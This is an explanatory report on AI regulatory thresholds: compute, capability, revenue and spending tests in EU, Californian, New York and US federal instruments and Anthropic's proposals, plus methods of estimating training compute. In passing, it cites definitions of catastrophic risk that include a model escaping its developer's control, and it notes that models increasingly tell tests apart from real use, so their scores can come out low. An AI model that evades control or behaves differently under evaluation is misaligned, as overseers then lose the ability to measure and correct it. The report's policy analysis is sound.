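# Thresholds of significance for AI training runs and deployments

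## What does it mean to call a training run or deployment significant?

A threshold of significance is a level of some measure above which people treat the training, release or use of an AI model as mattering for catastrophic risk and examine it more closely. The measure might be the amount of computation that went into the model, its score on a test of dangerous skills, or its number of users. The phrase comes from environmental review. Under the heading *Thresholds of Significance*, the California Code of Regulations uses it for the level past which an agency will normally call an environmental effect significant.

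A model just below a significance threshold is nearly the same as one just above it, so calling only the second significant is a decision about where to focus attention.

Somebody has to make that decision because there are too many models to examine them all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, drawn from a hand-curated, non-exhaustive list by the research group Epoch AI. In the same year, users uploaded about 1.18 million models to Hugging Face, a public repository. Many of these are modified copies of other models. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's own 2026 report, counts 151,448 derivatives of the Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day through the first seven months of 2026. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls for evaluators to fine-tune and otherwise enhance a model before they judge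 it, to draw out as much of its ability as they can. That is too much work to do for a million models a year.

### Training runs

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a training run is one continuous or planned process of computation that produces or changes those weights. Training usually has two phases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

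Post-training refines the base model. Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that the developer wants and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is right. Developers alternate between these techniques and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

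Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform during training. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second and so completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, but laws define the term by training compute because "near the highest capability" is hard to enforce.

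The boundary between one training run and the next is less clear than the definition suggests. A developer may pre-train a model once and keep post-training it for months, and other people may download published weights and fine-tune them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, counts the original run together with the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because requiring a fresh measurement, and perhaps a fresh assessment, for every fine-tuned version would bring back the million-model problem.

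### Releases and deployments

Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether inside the developer's company, through a paid service or by publishing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes releasing a model from deploying a system, which people often conflate. Releasing a model means giving others access to the model itself, either as downloadable weights or through a programming interface (an API) that the developer controls. Deploying a system means offering the model together with the software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model such as GPT-5 with a chat window, content processing and web access. The distinction matters for risk because published weights do not include the filters in the surrounding software, and the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards.

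SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a company that runs a powerful model only for its own staff has not deployed it under the statute. A separate provision covers internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months.

### What counts as catastrophic

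*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Catastrophic risk is then the chance of very large harm, which California's SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also result from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. Governor Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

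This definition specifies how severe the incident must be, but only loosely how likely. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", with no probability attached to either word, so a developer cannot tell from the definition alone whether a one-in-a-million chance of such an incident counts.

The words "single incident" in California's definition can also exclude large harms that are spread across many events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses about $500 billion a year as a rough estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised that cost by one percent would add $5 billion a year. If the extra damage came from many thousands of ordinary frauds and break-ins, none of them would meet the definition. Leaving out such harm may be the right choice for a law about catastrophes.

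SB 53 also excludes information that anyone could already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is based on marginal risk, which is the risk that one run or release adds to what would exist without it. Cumulative risk is the total from all runs and releases. A threshold on marginal risk will not catch a release that adds very little, even when the cumulative risk is alarming.

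### A closer look, or a stop

Disputes about thresholds often confuse whether a case deserves a closer look with whether it may go ahead. A trigger is a line that starts further assessment, while a limit forbids the developer to go ahead without added safeguards. Los Angeles City Planning states that an environmental threshold does not determine whether a project should be approved. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024, by contrast, promised limits, levels at which severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

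Terms vary across the literature. Koessler and colleagues describe a capability threshold as a "key trigger" for added safety measures, but if a release must wait until those measures are in place, the threshold works as a limit.

A threshold that works well as a trigger for evaluation can work badly as a limit. Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and a regulator sets a threshold that 50 models cross, including 9 of the dangerous ones. As a trigger, this threshold is excellent, because evaluators find 9 of the 10 dangerous models by examining 50 models instead of 1,000. The share of dangerous models among those they examine rises from 1 percent to 18 percent. As a limit, the same threshold would hold up 41 harmless models unnecessarily, and the tenth dangerous model would be released with what looks like official clearance.

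The measurement is the same in both cases, but the consequences of an error differ. A false alarm is a harmless case above the line, and a miss is a dangerous case below it. If there are F false alarms with an average loss of a, and M misses with an average loss of d, the total loss is F × a + M × d. For a trigger, a is the loss from an unnecessary assessment. For a limit, a is the loss from safeguards the model did not need, or the benefits users miss while the model is withheld. Raising the line reduces F and increases M. Because a is larger for a limit, a limit should be set higher than a trigger on the same measure, other things equal. Heim and Koessler also conclude that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. They add that a crude measure should carry only less burdensome and less definitive requirements, and that more burdensome ones should wait for a better measure.

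A trigger can be set too low. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a threshold based on computation may exclude small models with harmful abilities and also flood evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. If the evaluators in the invented example have time for 20 careful assessments and the trigger flags 50 models, they must either leave some models waiting or rush the assessments, and rushed assessments will also miss some harmful abilities.

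### What one could measure

Most thresholds use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for risk, which is hard to measure. The most familiar proxies are the resources that go into a training run. A compute threshold is set at a given amount of training compute. Energy and money are related proxies, since more computation generally needs more of both.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help in making a pathogen. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this had become the most common kind of threshold in companies' own safety frameworks by early 2025. A risk threshold uses the estimated probability and severity of harm directly, rather than a proxy such as capability, so its reliability depends on how accurate the estimate is.

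Other proposals judge significance by the developer or the deployment rather than the model. One measure is the developer's size, in revenue or headcount, on the theory that large companies build the dangerous systems and can afford to comply with regulation. Another is the deployment's reach, meaning how many people use the model and on what terms. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses reach for online platforms, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Terms of access matter too, because people can copy published weights and remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply a model's expected harm by a factor that depends on how it is released, though the factors are their own illustrative assumptions.

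### Four tests of a measure

Each of these measures can be judged by whether it tracks risk, whether anyone can know its value before the training run or deployment it is supposed to govern, whether outsiders can check it, and whether it is hard to game. Heim and Koessler include all four in their list of useful features, along with being easy to measure and sparing small firms. The Institute for Law & AI similarly asks for a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold that correlates with the risk or benefit at issue.

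California has written part of this into law. Starting no later than January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. None of the listed factors directly addresses whether a definition picks out the dangerous models; the closest is consistency with thresholds used elsewhere for managing catastrophic risk. The legislature did acknowledge in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

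Compute does only moderately well on the first test. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is loose. Capability is closer to the harm in this chain, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

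A developer can measure different things before a training run than before a release. Before a run, it can estimate the compute from the planned design and the amount of data, but it cannot yet test the model. Before a release, it can test the model but does not know how many people will use it. Heim and Koessler therefore exclude capability tests, risk estimates and user numbers as a first filter, at least for now.

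Third parties have trouble telling whether a model has crossed a company's threshold because, as Anterola and colleagues note, developers often rely on proprietary internal tests. Compute looks easier to verify, because the firm that rents out the chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. The general public has less information. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models, so Epoch AI has to estimate compute from hardware and usage patterns or, failing that, from benchmark scores. Estimating compute from benchmark scores is circular if the compute figure is then used to guess capability.

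A developer that cuts its compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the threshold was for. A benchmark threshold is easier to game, because a developer can lower the model's score without removing the ability being measured. Scores can also be too low without any cheating by the developer, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A developer could try to avoid a company-size threshold by training through a small subsidiary, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates together, presumably to prevent this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises a more basic objection, warning that thresholds based on the developer "may inadvertently ignore key players" (quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model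 Regulation*, 2025). For example, a company-size threshold would miss a small firm with a dangerous model even if the firm did nothing to evade it.

No candidate measure meets every criterion. Those that are available early and easy to check are crude, while those more closely tied to harm are available only later and depend on the developer's cooperation. Heim and Koessler therefore use compute first, to decide which models get capability tests, and then use those tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The tests can clear a harmless model that the compute threshold flagged, but they can't catch a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because it is never tested.

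## Where have laws and bills drawn the line?

Legislators have mostly used compute thresholds so far, ranging from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Nearly all of these thresholds trigger requirements for testing, documentation or reporting.

Two American documents from June 2026 depart from this pattern. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), replaces the compute threshold with a classified test of hacking ability. The *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines a compute threshold with tests of revenue and spending. Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft federal bill, which leaked in October.

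| Instrument | What it measures | Number | What follows from crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers start August 2, 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | Training compute, plus ability to generate language, images or video | More than 10²³ FLOP | Indication that the model is "general-purpose"; documentation and copyright duties | In use |
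| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and company revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than $500 million | Public safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 1, 2026 |
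| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training compute and company revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than $500 million | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | No public number | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | In force |
| Anthropic's June framework | Training compute, and AI revenue or research spending | More than 10²⁵ FLOP; more than $500 million or $1 billion a year | Testing, public reports, independent evaluation | Proposal |
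| Anthropic's draft bill, test for blocking a model | Imminent risk of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge may suspend the model | Private draft; Anthropic has said it will revise it |

Illinois has a similar bill, SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic supported it along with the California and New York bills, and describes all three as transparency bills.

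### A presumption that either side can contest

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A training plan doesn't show whether a model will have such capabilities, so under Article 51 any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that a run will reach it. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

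Under Article 52, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the duties apply.

The Commission can also go the other way and designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

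- the number of parameters (the model's weights)
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the cost, duration or energy use of training as a substitute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is, how readily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
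- the number of registered end users

This list includes nearly all the candidate measures, and it could let the Commission catch a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. But someone has to bring that model to the Commission's attention, and its developer has little reason to do so.

The rebuttal may matter more over time, because the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models while the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. If the leading models now take around 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure that comes up again in the American dispute below, a run just over the European threshold uses about one percent of their compute. Its developer might well have a good argument that the model doesn't match their capabilities. The Act treats successful rebuttals as exceptions, but they will become more common if the threshold stays fixed.

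The lower European figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to separate general-purpose models from narrow ones and is not a threshold for catastrophic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took that much training compute, combined with an ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose and so falls under this part of the Act. The provider must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The figure is indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech can exceed it without being covered.

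### Compute joined to revenue

The 10²⁶ figure in American state law goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of models above that threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a smaller size.

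The order also covered large computing clusters, setting the threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with that capacity running at full speed would complete 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

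California's SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ figure and added a revenue test. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Only large developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

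The revenue test matters because a company can afford a large training run without having much revenue. On Nvidia A100 chips, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8.9 million chip-hours at full speed, or about 22 million at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. At an assumed rent of $1.50 per chip-hour, those 22 million hours cost $33 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much. Newer chips should lower the price. A well-funded start-up with hardly any customers can therefore afford to cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP today, and a law that uses only a compute threshold will apply the same rules to it as to a very large company.

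The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at $100 million in compute costs. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's text, including the revenue test. New York's main addition is a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report a safety incident.

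Revenue is an odd measure of catastrophic risk. A laboratory with billions in investment but no product has no revenue, so in California it would owe only the lighter duties, however capable its models were. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earns $100 million in one year and $3 billion in the next stays in the lower tier until the following January. AI companies have grown about that fast. Revenue is a good measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance, which seems to be why the law uses it.

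### A line that the public cannot see

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model", but must first consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.

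The designation itself has very little effect. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can find out from the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can work with the government to choose those partners, so that operators of power grids or hospitals, for instance, can patch their systems early. Under a separate clause, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

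For hacking, this design measures the danger much more directly than a compute figure does, because a model qualifies based on its cyber skills, whatever its size. Secrecy also makes the test harder to game, because a developer can't train a model on unseen questions or prepare it to fail them. However, the order allows officials to share assessments with developers.

This approach also has clear drawbacks. Companies have no figure to use when planning a training run, and outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly to rival firms. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking is not covered. The Congressional Research Service says gaps could also open if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order itself does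 not define "covered frontier model".

Trump's June 2 order set up a trigger with no binding consequences, but that month the government also restricted two Anthropic models under export-control law, which was written for another purpose. Anthropic halted access to both models on June 12 because of the restrictions. The government lifted them on June 30, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Congressional Research Service describes the case as one of a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

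### Drawing the line around the developer

California uses revenue to decide how extensive a frontier developer's obligations are. A law could go further and use developers' characteristics to decide which developers it covers. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), and suggest a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

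They argue in part that training compute is becoming a weaker signal. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning and from letting it compute for longer on each question, and a threshold designed around one large pre-training run captures this poorly.

The other part is that the rules are meant to address worrying activities, many of which belong to a company rather than to any one of its models. These include how well the company guards its weights and research secrets, how it uses unreleased models internally, and how much it lets safety staff see. A law that attaches duties to a model at release can't easily cover these activities.

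Spending is also a practical measure. A company knows its research budget before a run begins, its accountants already calculate something close to the required figure, and the measure doesn't become obsolete when engineers find a cheaper way to train.

Ball later wrote the idea into a proposal for a federal statute, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. Developers that spend enough on AI research each year would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. A second duty, to publish a description of how a model is meant to behave, would depend on the number of monthly users. This seems sensible, because building a dangerous system takes resources, and explaining a model's behaviour matters more when more people are exposed to it.

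A company threshold can miss a small firm with a dangerous model, an objection California's expert report had already raised. A compute threshold misses many of the same cases, because a firm that finds a cheap route to a dangerous capability will spend little on compute as well. But it does catch a small company that rents a great many chips for one big run, which a company threshold set at a billion dollars of research spending would miss. To cover both cases, the law needs some other backstop, such as a power to designate individual models.

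Another objection, that a company-level threshold burdens rich companies' harmless projects, is easier to answer. The duties can apply only to the company's riskiest models, and a company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI can afford to write a safety framework.

Evasion is a harder problem. Laws can address evasion through small subsidiaries by counting affiliates together, as California does, but companies also have a lot of freedom in what they label as AI research.

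Four invented developers show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose all of them offer their models in both the EU and California.

| Invented developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $60 million revenue, $200 million research spending | Presumed systemic risk | Outside | Outside |
| Laboratory without products: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $1.5 billion research spending | Presumed systemic risk | Lighter duties | Inside |
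| Retail group: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $50 billion revenue, of which $40 million from AI, $900 million AI research spending | Presumed systemic risk | Full duties | Outside |
| Small firm with a strong hacking model: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $10 million revenue, $30 million research spending | Only if the Commission designates it | Outside | Outside |

California and Anthropic treat the retail group differently because California counts all revenue and Anthropic counts only revenue from AI. Order 14409 is the only instrument with a measure aimed at the small firm with the hacking model, and that firm would have to come forward on its own initiative.

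Joining tests with "and" can only shrink the group that a law covers. In the invented example from the previous section, a threshold flagged 50 of 1,000 models and caught 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Suppose a revenue test then removes 20 harmless models and 2 dangerous ones, all from small firms. Evaluators now have 28 models to examine, and 25 percent of them are dangerous, up from 18 percent. But the number of dangerous models left unexamined rises from one to three. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the small firms' models could do, which revenue doesn't measure.

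### The dispute over Anthropic's bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their frontier models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it.

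The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend a model.

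The draft contains a trigger for testing and reporting and a limit on release and use. Critics from opposite sides objected to both.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, criticized the draft bill's threshold, which classifies models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he criticized the threshold again on November 30, arguing that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals. It puts the threshold at about a hundredth of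 the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of the leading models.

The point about fixed costs is correct but incomplete. If compliance costs $5 million a year (an invented figure), that is one percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and ten percent for one that earns $50 million. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since it would be among the larger companies that spend a smaller share of their revenue on compliance.

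Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it trains models above 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Almost no start-up comes near either dollar amount, and the $500 million threshold rises with inflation.

Sacks's objection therefore mostly fails if the October draft kept this second condition. If the bill relies on compute alone, he is probably right about the direction, and "eventually" might not be long, since 10²⁵ FLOP gets cheaper every year. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that it kept the condition. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the revenue and spending tests to the framework and leaves open whether the bill repeats them.

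Sacks and Anthropic's framework also differ on what the threshold should track. Sacks wants it to rise as the leading companies advance. Anthropic's framework assumes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time. It provides for a review of the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a capability threshold may have to replace the current one. A threshold kept just below the largest models would burden small firms less, but it would also exempt models with a dangerous level of ability as soon as the leading companies had moved past that level.

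Safety advocates criticized the limit. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people or cause less than a billion dollars of damage, or against AI-powered fraud. This slightly overstates the case, because the duties to test and report would still apply to such a model, though the government could not block it.

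The stronger criticism is that the draft's numbers come almost unchanged from California's definition of catastrophic risk. California uses that definition to determine what a developer must assess and describe, while the draft uses the numbers as the condition for stopping a model. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, where California requires it to be material. Someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen may still need months of laboratory work, so the deaths would not be imminent in the ordinary sense on the day of release, and a judge who reads the statute strictly might have to allow the release.

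The June framework had been broader. One of its options for blocking models applied when an evaluation found a "significant" risk of catastrophic harm, and did not mention imminence. An agency could also halt a developer's further releases if the required evaluation was missing or the evaluator had lacked time or access. These procedural grounds are useful because they let the government act without proving that a disaster is coming. The framework also listed automated research and development as a fourth category of risk, which the draft's blocking test leaves out.

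A respectable reason for a high limit is that a government that can easily stop a model can also stop one for political reasons. The framework has safeguards against overreach, including a requirement to go through the courts. Anthropic had just lost nearly three weeks of access to its best models through export controls. On its face, the clause that bars every other agency from suspending a model would make such a loss hard to repeat. The clause is probably both prudent and self-serving to some degree.

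The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic had opposed any such override unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft includes a weaker power to block models, so it does not obviously meet that condition.

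Not all specialists were hostile to Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that others were angrier, and that by October 20 Anthropic had said it would revise the draft.

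### After the draft

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Several of the outline's five principles go well beyond the October draft.

1. Developers would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models, with government authority to block unsafe ones.
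3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. The National gives the proposed period as 60 to 90 days.
5. The pace of development would depend on the progress of safeguards. If a model's capabilities passed certain levels and protection had not kept up, the government could stop its training or deployment.

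The fifth principle is a capability limit that would be hard to write into law, because it would require a way to measure safeguards as well as ability. It also applies to training, which the 50-person test for release and use does not clearly cover.

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. That is a clear retreat from the preemption in the draft. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic will test a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself, and that it has postponed pre-training its next advanced model from November to January.

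Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", in Casar's words, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This limit is defined purely by capability, and to enforce it somebody would have to decide, before the model exists, that humans could not control it. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

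None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that the Democrats won both chambers in November and that an AI bill might well get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto.

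## How is the size of a training run measured?

Applying any compute threshold requires knowing how many operations a training run took. In practice developers estimate the number, and Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard way to do it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe two approaches, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. Developers may use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent.

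### Counting from the design

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, and each parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the token, the training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

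C ≈ 6 × P × D

Llama 3.1 405B is a 2024 model and now far from the frontier, but it is a good example because Meta published its figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports the same figure.

The formula omits the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. Meta used a length of about 8,000 tokens for most of the pre-training, at which attention adds roughly 4 percent, so omitting it has little effect on the estimate here.

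The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, P must be the number of parameters used per token. If a hypothetical model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, calculating with the full count would make the estimate twenty times too high.

The parameter count alone is a poor measure of a training run's size. Two of the anonymous models in the European Commission's guidelines have 3.8 billion and 600 million parameters. The smaller one took about 70 percent more compute because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the larger one.

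### Counting from the hardware

The other approach multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and their utilisation (U), which is the share of peak speed that they actually achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest, on Nvidia H100s with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have completed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The Llama Team reports a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, which brings the total down to between 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

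This is 10 to 25 percent above the count from the design. Interruptions probably explain part of the gap. The team had 466 of them in one 54-day period and reports only that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. Subtracting 10 percent for interruptions leaves 3.8 to 4.2 × 10²⁵. With or without this adjustment, the model is well above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and well below California's 10²⁶.

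Utilisation is the weak point of this method. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples. That assumption gives an estimate of 5.5 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B. This is 45 percent above the design count and, if the design count is right, just outside the permitted margin of error.

The two methods put the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model on opposite sides of the European threshold. With about 15 trillion tokens, the design count is 6.3 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold. But Meta lists 7 million chip-hours for the model, which at 41 percent utilisation gives 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it. Perhaps the chips ran less efficiently on the smaller model, or the hours include work other than pre-training. An outsider can't tell which from the published figures.

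Heim and Koessler recommended following the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring compute, but thought the exact details were not critical because the compute of large runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 percent error amounts to a little over two months of growth. Their reasoning is fair for a threshold that only has to separate one generation of models from the next. The error matters more for a developer whose estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, just below a threshold of 10²⁵, because a 30 percent margin allows the true figure to be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

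### What belongs in the total

Larger discrepancies come from deciding which computation to count. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines also specify what to count in some particular cases, but the Commission warns that the list of exclusions may change with the technology.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
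|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
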